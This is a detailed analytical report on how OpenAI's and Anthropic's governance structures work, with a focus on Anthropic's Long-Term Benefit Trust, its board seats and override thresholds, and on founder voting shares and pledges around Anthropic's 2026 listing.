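OpenAI had promised the states that, within a year, a second Foundation director would not sit on the PBC's board. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He sits on the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which in October 2025 would have meant someone already on the Foundation's board. But a new director with Christiano's expertise is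 closer to what the campaigners had asked for, and his appointment is some evidence that OpenAI takes the committee seriously.

The other 2026 appointments strengthened the boards' links with finance. In July, David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. If nobody has left since the recapitalisation, the Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board.

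New shareholders will have little power over either board. Holders of two-thirds of the PBC's shares can remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and only the Foundation can appoint replacements. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of all the other shares would have to vote for it.

The recapitalisation also changed the rules for dismissing the chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, found that a dismissal now needs the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If the PBC has eight non-employee directors, six would have to agree. Under the old rule, any six members of an 11-person board could have dismissed the chief executive.

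The new rule can also work against Altman, because it takes away employees' votes, including his own. Under it, any two of the three outside directors on the 2023 board could have dismissed him without Sutskever. A majority of the Foundation's directors could get round the two-thirds requirement by replacing PBC directors who refused to act, though the two boards have mostly the same members.

### How much of the commitment held

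OpenAI most easily changed the limits that nobody outside the company protected. It loosened the profit cap without announcing the change, then abolished the cap. The founders had given the directors control of the bylaws and had made nobody in particular responsible for the Charter. All this is consistent with the founders having expected to revise their arrangements, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might.

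The nonprofit's control lasted longer because outsiders could defend it. OpenAI's leaders tried to end it in 2024, when SoftBank and other investors wanted a simpler company, and gave up after two attorneys general intervened. The arrangement therefore constrained OpenAI to some extent, but its survival is poor evidence that the people running the company in 2024 wanted that constraint.

The founders deserve some credit for choosing a legal form that attorneys general supervise. If they had started an ordinary company in 2015, as Musk had suggested, no attorney general could have delayed a change of structure for a year on humanity's behalf. But American charities have to dedicate their assets to charitable purposes to get their tax exemption, so the founders may have included that clause without much thought. Altman was the only founder still on the board when OpenAI proposed to end the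 nonprofit's control, so the proposal is little evidence of what the others had intended.

OpenAI's main defence of the December 2024 plan was that it needed far more capital than investors would provide under the old structure. That may have justified removing the profit cap, but it did not justify OpenAI's leaders asking to be released from the founders' promise of nonprofit control as well. Investors later valued OpenAI at $852 billion while the Foundation still appointed every director.

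## How Anthropic's trust gained the power to elect directors

State attorneys general could defend OpenAI's mission because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so its founders had to create an outside body to defend its mission. They announced this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023, and in April 2026 Anthropic said that the trust's appointees had become a majority of its board. The majority lasted 38 days, until one appointee resigned. The trustees had still not replaced him in early October, six weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing.

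### The trust's legal form

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries and requires its trustees to pursue a stated aim. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that this aim mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. All three lawyers helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their article is a good guide to how the trust is meant to work but not an independent assessment of it.

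The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting its purpose, so the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. Delaware law permits this, and a trust that nobody could enforce would be worse. But Anthropic is very unlikely to sue the trustees for being too lenient with it, and the public cannot sue them.

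Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Trustees hold no equity and do not share in Anthropic's profits, as Anthropic repeated when it announced a new trustee in 2026, but they are paid.

Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, because the other trustees regularly reassess each one. Short terms could also make an outspoken trustee easier to drop. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments to the trust, so the company can give its views every time a seat comes up, although it has no vote.

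The trust's Class T stock lets it elect and remove certain directors. It held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when, according to loops, Anthropic consolidated them into one. The power to remove directors is important because it gives them a reason to keep listening to the trustees after taking office.

The trust's published terms do not bar the directors its trustees elect from holding Anthropic shares, so these directors could apparently gain from a higher share price. In this respect the trust is weaker than OpenAI's 2019 rule, which limited shareholding by board members.

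### From one seat to four

In the original plan, the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic promised that, in any event, the trust would elect a majority within four years, by 2027. It chose a gradual handover because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought that a young company works best with few people to consult.

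| Date | Change on the board | Directors chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the trust | None |
| About May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
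| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

The trust reached a majority more than a year before the deadline. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' article gives the dates or sums for the separate steps, so it is unclear when the trust first had the right to fill a majority of seats. It had that right by April 2026, and may have had it much earlier because Anthropic raised money quickly. If so, the trustees left some of their power unused. They were slow to fill their first seat, which they had the right to fill from 2023 but did not fill until about May 2024.

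It is also unclear who made up the majority. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Kreps and Hastings, but did not say so of Liddell. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who examined the announcements, thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the fourth trust appointee. If so, the majority announced in April included a co-founder who was also the company's president. By October, loops could identify Liddell as a trust appointee by elimination, because the two Amodeis held the two seats that common shareholders elect. That is good evidence about the board in October, but it doesn't establish whom Anthropic was counting in April.

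Kreps's departure left three directors elected by the trust and three others. When the board ties, the chief executive has the deciding vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So from 22 May, Dario Amodei, his sister and the investors' director could win an ordinary vote against the trust's three. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October. In the meantime, Anthropic had filed confidentially for its listing and amended its charter to prepare for it.

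As far as is known, nobody outside the trust was stopping it from filling the empty seat. Finding a director for a company of Anthropic's size can take months, and the trustees may have been content with how the board was working. Still, if they saw their majority as an essential safeguard, they would have had good reason to restore it before the company went public.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

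Anthropic's board and managers, not the trustees, have the power to dismiss its chief executive, set its safety policy or delay a product. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal with extreme events and not to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, it expected the trust to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test new models carefully for catastrophic risks and not simply to be first to market.

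If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could ask for the test results, under an agreement that entitles them to any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic could withhold some material, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees could then try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could remove the directors they had elected and appoint others who favoured a delay. If all of the trust's four seats were filled, the new directors could outvote the other three.

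This would be a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would have to find as many as four people willing to join the board during a conflict, and they would need to understand the technical dispute well enough to vote on it. The threat of removal might work faster, if the existing directors believed it.

The trustees would also need to hear about the danger in time. Their Class T stock entitles them to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Two examples that loops gives from the charter are Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. The published examples do not include an ordinary product launch. OpenAI's directors had no effective formal right to notice of ChatGPT's launch, and two of them learned of it from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees are better placed as long as management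 consults them, as it says it does.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important company decisions, but notes that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that govern the trust. The trust can veto at least one change, because the charter requires its consent to convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares. However, the 2023 descriptions mention only that the trust receives notice of major business decisions, which is useful mainly because it gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

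Of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on Anthropic's stock market filing. The report also says that because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust, which is supposed to be independent of the founders, has therefore made it possible for a founder to have a formal role in choosing directors, although the trustees do not have to accept anyone she suggests for the board seats they fill.

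### The trustees

The first trustees included two people known for their work on the risks of advanced technology. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research institute that advises the US government on security. Zach Robinson led an effective altruism organisation. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, ran global health and development charities.

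Only Shah remains. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July and Stubbs in October. The fourth current trustee is Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat is vacant, and no later change is publicly known. Going by the announced arrivals and departures, the trust has not had all five members since Matheny left.

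The trust has a health executive, a security specialist, an economist and a physicist, but nobody whose career has been in AI safety. Anthropic said in January that the membership reflects how widely AI will affect society, including global health and international security. Kingston agreed that foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented but thought that the danger of losing control of AI was less so. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

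The change of trustees left the trust with less expertise in AI. If Anthropic's researchers told the trustees that a model was safe, Christiano could have examined their reasoning himself, but the present trustees would probably have to find someone else to do it. So, probably, would most of the directors they have chosen. Anthropic points out that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which is relevant experience of releasing risky products under strict rules, but not of AI. The change did not necessarily make the trust more obedient. Bernanke hardly needs Anthropic's approval, and someone who has run a central bank is used to making unpopular decisions.

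Cuéllar left the trust in August, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which raises a more direct question about independence. A trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the published ban on equity does not remove that reason. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee. A waiting period before a trustee could join the company would have removed the doubt, but the published terms do not mention one.

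### Who gave up the seats

The 2023 plan changed the balance on the board by giving the trust a growing number of seats and creating a new seat for investors in that year's funding round and later ones. If the five seats in the lawyers' description included the new one, control of them would have changed as follows.

| Stage | Chosen by the trust | Chosen by recent investors | Chosen by others |
|---|---|---|---|
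| Start of the plan, five seats | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| End of the plan, five seats | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| October 2026, seven seats | 4 | 1 | 2, by common shareholders |
| After the listing, if still seven seats | 4 | 0 | 3, by a vote in which the founders have a majority |

The 2023 documents do not specify who chose the directors for the three remaining seats at the start. Founders usually hold much of a young company's common stock, so Anthropic's founders probably had the most influence over at least two of those seats, and both Amodeis were directors. Only one such seat would have remained by the end of the plan, and one of the Amodeis would have needed support from the trust or the investors to stay on the board. Anthropic enlarged the board to seven, which let both of them keep seats that the trust does not control. That may also explain why Daniela Amodei could have counted as a trust appointee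 at one point.

The founders gained even more power over the board at the listing. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, their jointly held Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote for every director whom the trust does not elect. If they vote together, they can therefore fill all three of those seats, including the one that had belonged to outside investors, who no longer have a seat of their own. The trust's portion of the board has hardly changed, from a planned 60% to 57%.

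How much control the founders gave up to the trust depends on who would otherwise have held its four seats. With one vote per share, investors would have held them. The founders' percentage fell each time Anthropic sold new shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% in 2026. If each of the seven founders had held that much, together they would have had about 14% of the votes, too few to elect anyone the other shareholders opposed.

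On that comparison, the founders gave seats they were going to lose anyway to people more likely to sympathise with them. Anthropic's own board picked the first trustees. The trust shares the company's mission and has no financial reason to demand higher profits, so the founders have less to fear from it than from a hedge fund that wants costs cut. A buyer with a bare majority of the ordinary shares could not replace most of the board without the trust's help, because shareholders need a larger majority to change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's leaders saw a similar advantage in 2025, when they considered giving the nonprofit special voting powers to keep Musk out.

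But the founders might have asked for shares with extra votes in electing the whole board, as other technology founders have. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the founders' new votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Investors bought the shares anyway, so they might well have accepted founder control of all seven seats. Compared with that arrangement, the founders gave up four seats to the trust, and with them the final say over who runs the company. It is less certain that they could have got such terms in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and needed the money more.

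The timing counts somewhat in the founders' favour. An early version of the trust was already in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, when the founders presumably still held most of the company and were years away from losing control of the board. They could have waited to see how strong their position became. But they had worked at OpenAI and knew how expensive this research was, so they must have expected heavy dilution, which would have made it much easier to give away future board seats they expected to lose anyway.

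Investors gave up less than the table suggests. Those who bought shares after September 2023 knew about the trust and could factor it into the price, and even the first investors had seen the 2021 plan. None of them paid for a power without knowing they could lose it. The same is true of people who bought shares at the listing, although critics quoted by Kahn complained that the trust and the founders' votes together would leave the public little say.

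The founders' clearest sacrifice is job security. Four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei, and his shares would not protect him, just as being a founder did not protect Altman from OpenAI's board. How much security Amodei gave up depends on how likely the trustees are to elect directors who would dismiss him.

### No known dispute with management

There is no public case of trust-elected directors opposing Anthropic's management, or of the trust removing a director, delaying a model or forcing a change of policy.

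That is weak evidence that the trust is powerless. Boards seldom publish their disagreements, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors settled theirs with Unilever in private for about twenty years. A trust that worked perfectly might never have to vote anyone down, because managers would avoid proposals they expected it to reject. Its appointees also held a full majority for less than six weeks, so they had little time to outvote anyone.

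It is equally weak evidence that the trust works. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast in these years, so its mission and its business seldom conflicted sharply in public. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would get to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission, and recalled what had happened to OpenAI's directors three years earlier.

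The trustees who have left praised Anthropic, but their praise is weak evidence in its favor. In January 2026 Robinson said he had been impressed by how far Anthropic's commitment to safety had endured as it grew, and Bahl praised the seriousness of its leaders. Both had seen the company from the inside for more than two years and held no shares in it. But their comments appeared in Anthropic's own announcement of their departure, where a trustee with complaints would probably have been polite or said nothing.

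## How Anthropic's trust can be overruled or changed

The trust can protect Anthropic's mission only if nobody can easily take its powers away. Its terms have always included an override clause that lets a large enough majority of shareholders rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. Since the 2026 listing, a committee of Anthropic's board can also object to the trust's choice for one of its four board seats, and the company's staff then decide.

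### The clause and the case against it

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act alone, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They said the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and as more powerful technology made commitment more important.

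Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gave the size of the supermajority. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety practices on AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to overrule it. They might never need to, since trustees might avoid upsetting shareholders who could take away their powers. He also suspected that the terms were weak, because Anthropic could easily have published the percentage and hadn't. He didn't object to a check on the trustees, but he wanted outsiders to be able to assess it.

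Some commenters were more pessimistic than he was. One thought outsiders should assume any such structure is mediocre until they see good evidence otherwise, even if such evidence is hard to provide. Another, in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Google and Amazon would not have invested unless they had more power than the trust or the employees. Someone answered that investors will often accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. That is a good reply, since Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI without getting a board seat.

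### The thresholds

Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which he published on AI Lab Watch, gives the votes needed to change the parts of the charter that protect the trust, which could be done in either of two ways.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
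| Group by group | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the first-round investors' shares and of other investors' voting shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the first-round investors' shares and 75% of other investors' voting shares |
| All voting shares together | 75% | 85% |

The group-by-group route required founders and investors to cooperate, and employees' shares did not count. If the seven founders held equal numbers of shares, four of them had to agree at first, and six from November 2025. Anthropic had written publicly of "sufficiently large supermajorities", which Stein-Perlman found odd and misleading, because a bare majority of each group was enough until November 2025.

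Investors could have used the other route without the founders only if they held enough voting shares. The certificate excluded non-voting shares, and Anthropic had sold both voting and non-voting shares. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the listing, but both hold non-voting Class N shares, so they can't use them to overrule the trust.

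The certificate also required the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so at least two of the three directors the trust elected would have had to agree to weaken the trust, which could also remove them. On a board of seven, it would mean six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the trust a great deal of protection against changes to the certificate, but he pointed out that it might not protect the trust agreement, a separate, unpublished document.

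He later came to think, tentatively, that the thresholds were reasonable. He had also worried that Anthropic and its shareholders had the right to enforce the trust, until an independent person told him that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. The first hard evidence therefore made the trust look stronger than he, its main critic, had feared, but he still wanted to see the agreement.

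The certificate also shows when the trust could elect directors, which Anthropic's announcements had left unclear. The trust had the right to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024, but its appointees didn't become a majority until April 2026, about 17 months later. Shareholders didn't need to override the trust to keep it in a minority during that time, because the trustees hadn't filled the seats.

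### The trust agreement

In October 2026, loops examined the latest version of the certificate and found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. Any means of dismantling the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. In the earlier version, Stein-Perlman had noticed an article that seemed to protect the trust's powers for as long as the Class T stock existed. This was hard to reconcile with the amendment thresholds, and he assumed he had misunderstood the article.

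loops also found signs that the trust was a party to another private contract, the Voting Agreement, which might have obliged it to choose directors in certain ways. As late as 22 October, Bilanz reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as the last two of the statement's 33 exhibits. The trust agreement seems to have become public 24 days before the stock listing and three years after Anthropic announced the trust. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but no Voting Agreement under that name. Companies commonly end voting agreements when they go public.

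Anthropic has now published the agreement, which weakens Stein-Perlman's suspicion about the secrecy, but the company had little choice about how much to disclose once it wanted to sell shares to the public. Before the agreement was published, recruits and officials had to rely on Anthropic's description to judge how firm the commitment was.

### Who could end the trust now

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on a TechCrunch report about the filing, says the trust will last until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves.

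Outside shareholders would struggle to reach 85% of the ordinary votes without the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in all. Based on his figures, Anthropic had about 17 billion shares of all kinds before the listing. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic created own about a third of the company in non-voting shares, which leaves around 12 billion Class A shares. The founders therefore have roughly 14% of the ordinary votes, and anything over 15% would block the change. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which might bring the total above 15%.

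Low turnout makes 85% even harder to reach. Many small shareholders never vote, and if the threshold is a proportion of all existing shares, as it was in the old certificate, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the trust.

The founders may lose their near-veto because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their percentage of the votes will also fall if Amazon or Google sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, because those shares will then gain votes.

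For now, shareholders also have little to gain from ending the trust. If the trust ended while the founders' Class F share still existed, that share's 50.1% of the vote would presumably let the founders choose the whole board. Shareholders would want that only if they expected the founders to be better for profits than the trust's directors. They might well expect this if the trustees were delaying a lucrative model that the founders wanted to release, which is the kind of conflict the trust was created for.

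The filing also provides for the Class T share to lapse or pass to a new owner. KSL reports that Anthropic's stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new owner had no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That is a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because the directors would balance profit and mission themselves and almost nobody can sue them.

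Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. If the trust were gone too, ordinary shareholders would control the company, but a buyer would need two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Anthropic has therefore planned to protect the board from a quick investor takeover even without the trust.

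### The designated director

The trust elects four of the seven directors, but its power over one of them, the "designated" director, is limited. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's nominee for that seat, or refuse to let the trust remove that director without cause, meaning without an allegation of misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide by a vote.

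Employees vote through their Class E shares, which the founders don't hold. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

The trust's majority depends on the one director whom the committee and the staff can refuse. Without that director, the trust has only three of the seven seats.

The founders also have a say on the committee because one of them, Daniela Amodei, is a member. She cannot decide alone, and the other members may disagree with her.

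The rule was probably new in 2026. Stein-Perlman did not report anything like it in the earlier certificate, and loops described the trust's four seats in early October without mentioning it. If so, the trustees probably agreed to it. The trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board, so under the procedures that Morley and colleagues described, a material change to its rights needed either the trustees' consent or a supermajority of shareholders. There is no report that shareholders forced the change. It is unclear what, if anything, the trustees received in return.

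### A dispute over the designated seat

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a new model, and the founders want to release it. The founders have chosen three directors who agree with them. Three of the trust's directors favour a delay, but the designated director sides with the founders, so the board votes four to three for release. The trustees decide to replace the designated director, who disagreed with them but did nothing wrong.

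Because the trustees have no cause for removing the director, they need the committee's approval. Daniela Amodei argues against the removal, and the committee refuses. Anthropic's employees then vote, and if they support the trust, the director is removed. The trustees still have to fill the seat, and the committee can refuse their nominee too, which would lead to a second employee vote.

| What happens | Designated seat | Board vote on a delay |
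|---|---|---|
| The committee approves both the removal and the new nominee | The trust's new choice | 4–3 for a delay |
| The committee refuses, but the staff support the trust both times | The trust's new choice | 4–3 for a delay |
| The committee refuses the removal, and the staff agree | The same director | 4–3 for release |
| The director goes, but the committee and the staff reject the nominee | Empty | 3–3, and the chief executive decides |

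The last row assumes that the chief executive can still break ties, as he could before the listing. If he can, the founders need only an empty seat, not the designated director's support, and Anthropic's board still had a vacancy in late October. Waiting for the director's term to end might not help the trustees either, because a Delaware director normally stays in office until a successor is elected.

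The trustees would have some ways to resist. If they accused the director of misconduct, the committee could not block the removal, though it could still refuse the replacement. If any of their other three directors sat on the nominating committee, the trustees could replace those directors with people more willing to approve their choice. They could also explain their concerns to the staff, some of whom would know more about the model's dangers than the trustees do.

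Likewise, if the founders' three directors supported Dario Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him to dismiss him. The designated director could therefore save him, and the staff could keep that director in place, so he is more secure than you would expect from the trust's four seats.

How employees would vote is hard to predict. They might have joined because they cared about safety, but many also own shares. If an employee has $5 million in Anthropic stock and expects a long delay to reduce the price by 10%, supporting the trust could cost them $500,000. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter siding with their chief executive against a board that had put their wealth at risk, although some signed for other reasons. A formal vote would at least be calmer than a mass threat to resign, and a secret ballot would remove some of the pressure to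 follow colleagues.

According to the Chinese article, Anthropic seems to have turned the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 into a formal rule. But the rule does not stop employees from threatening to leave over something else. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's staff could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, whether or not they had been asked to vote.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

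Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Taken literally, this overstates their power, because they cannot remove the trust's other three directors, put their own candidate in the designated seat or abolish the trust. The committee also has to refuse the trust's choice before the staff can vote, so the founders cannot call that vote by themselves.

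In practice, though, he is right about the decisions that matter most. If the committee and the staff agree with the founders, they can stop the trust from assembling a majority against the founders. To win a vote on a model's release or on Amodei's job, the founders only need to keep the trust from getting its fourth vote.

Even then, the trust's three other directors could argue against a decision, demand information and make the disagreement harder to hide. If the founders disagree among themselves, or the staff side with the trustees, the trust can still get its majority.

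### A planned exit or a sensible safeguard

The override clause could mean that the founders expected to revise the trust once it became inconvenient. It could equally be a sensible precaution against bad trustees, which founders who sincerely wanted to be bound might still want. The trustees choose their own successors, have no term limits and answer to no beneficiaries. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If three trustees became careless, or decided that Anthropic should serve their own cause, they could do a lot of damage before anyone found a lawful way to stop them.

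The original thresholds fit the second explanation better. They rose from 75% to 85%, and from bare majorities to 75% of most groups, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Founders who planned to escape the trust's control would have wanted the thresholds to stay low as Anthropic became more valuable. But the clause was also easiest to use when the trust had the least power, so the founders took little risk in the early years, when they knew least about how the trustees would behave.

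Stokel-Walker also wrote that changing the structure would be very difficult because so many parties would have to agree. That is true of abolishing the trust, which takes an 85% vote. Shareholders would probably reach that threshold only if the trustees had alarmed almost everyone, including the founders. The rule is a reasonable safeguard against rogue trustees, but founders who simply wanted more freedom would find it hard to use.

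The designated seat is more troubling because the check on it is much easier to use, requiring one refusal by a committee and one staff vote. The staff are a reasonable choice to settle a dispute, since they understand the technology better than most shareholders and the founders can't vote with them. But they work for managers who may be on one side of the dispute, and they own shares whose price may depend on the result. They are less independent than the attorneys general who have a say over changes at OpenAI.

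Protection against bad trustees also doesn't seem to require a founder on the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, so she can vote on whether to challenge the trust's choice for the board seat that her brother's job might depend on.

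## The shares Anthropic's founders kept, pledged and created

Unlike Altman, Anthropic's founders kept their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each of the seven holds about 240 million shares. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the November 2026 offering, each stake was worth about $19.9 billion. The founders have promised to give most of this to charity. For the listing, they also created Class F shares, which give them a majority of the votes on most questions put to shareholders.

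### What each founder owns

A founder's 240 million shares are about 1.4% of the company, or about 2% of the voting shares. Dario Amodei has no more than the others, because the founders split the company fairly evenly, as he said on a podcast that The Next Web cites. The table assumes that none of them sold shares in the offering.

| Share price | Value of one founder's stake | Left after giving away 80% |
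|---|---|---|
| About $59, last private funding round | $14.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83, offer price | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $97.17, close on the first day of trading | $23.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $87.64, close on 23 November | $21.0 billion | $4.2 billion |

Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, used the first-day value when he put Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion.

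The founders who run the company are also well paid. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on an early copy of the stock market filing, puts Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, largely in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei's at $16.4 million. Altman's salary in 2024 was $76,001.

### The promise to give away 80%

The pledge became widely known through Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* dates to 26 January 2026. Amodei wrote that all the co-founders "have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". His reason, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day, was that AI might concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society".

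Anthropic repeated the pledge in its October filing with slightly different wording. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders have each promised 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", which is narrower than 80% of their wealth. The difference is small for anyone whose wealth is almost entirely Anthropic stock.

The pledges have no legal force. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and has left the timing, amounts and recipients open. A founder could therefore change their mind and keep the other $15.9 billion. No charity could sue for the money, because the founders have not promised it to a particular one.

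The founders could give the shares to working charities, to their own foundations, or to donor-advised funds, which hold a donor's gift until the donor recommends where to send it. These funds do not have to pay out anything in a given year, so a founder could fulfil the pledge long before the money helped anyone. A founder who gave shares to a foundation might not lose much influence if they helped run it and decided how it voted those shares. Dario Amodei already votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, though it is unclear whether he donated those shares or whether they count towards his pledge.

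No founder is otherwise known to have given away any of the pledged stock. The founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to 365 days after 18 November 2026, although they may be able to sell some after about 180 days, in May 2027. It would be unfair to read much into the lack of donations before then.

Anthropic itself has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and has distributed the first $500,000, to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a toy programme. It also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its Public Benefit Fund, which has no timetable for paying anything out. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so they bear about a tenth of the cost of these gifts.

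The pledge resembles what Quek calls tied hands, because a founder is penalized only for backing down. The penalty is embarrassment, and perhaps the loss of some staff who had believed the promise. That might be enough to keep the founders to their pledge, since they have spent years asking others to trust them, but it is small compared with $15.9 billion. Repeating the pledge in a securities filing does little to strengthen it, since Anthropic said in the same document that the founders could revoke it.

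The pledge is more informative than Altman's choice in 2019 because the founders' stakes were already worth billions of dollars when Amodei published his essay, so they knew roughly how much they were promising. But someone who wanted only to look generous could have made the same revocable promise at no immediate cost. A founder who keeps the promise will still have about $4 billion, and even a fairly greedy person might accept that.

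### How the Class F share works

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

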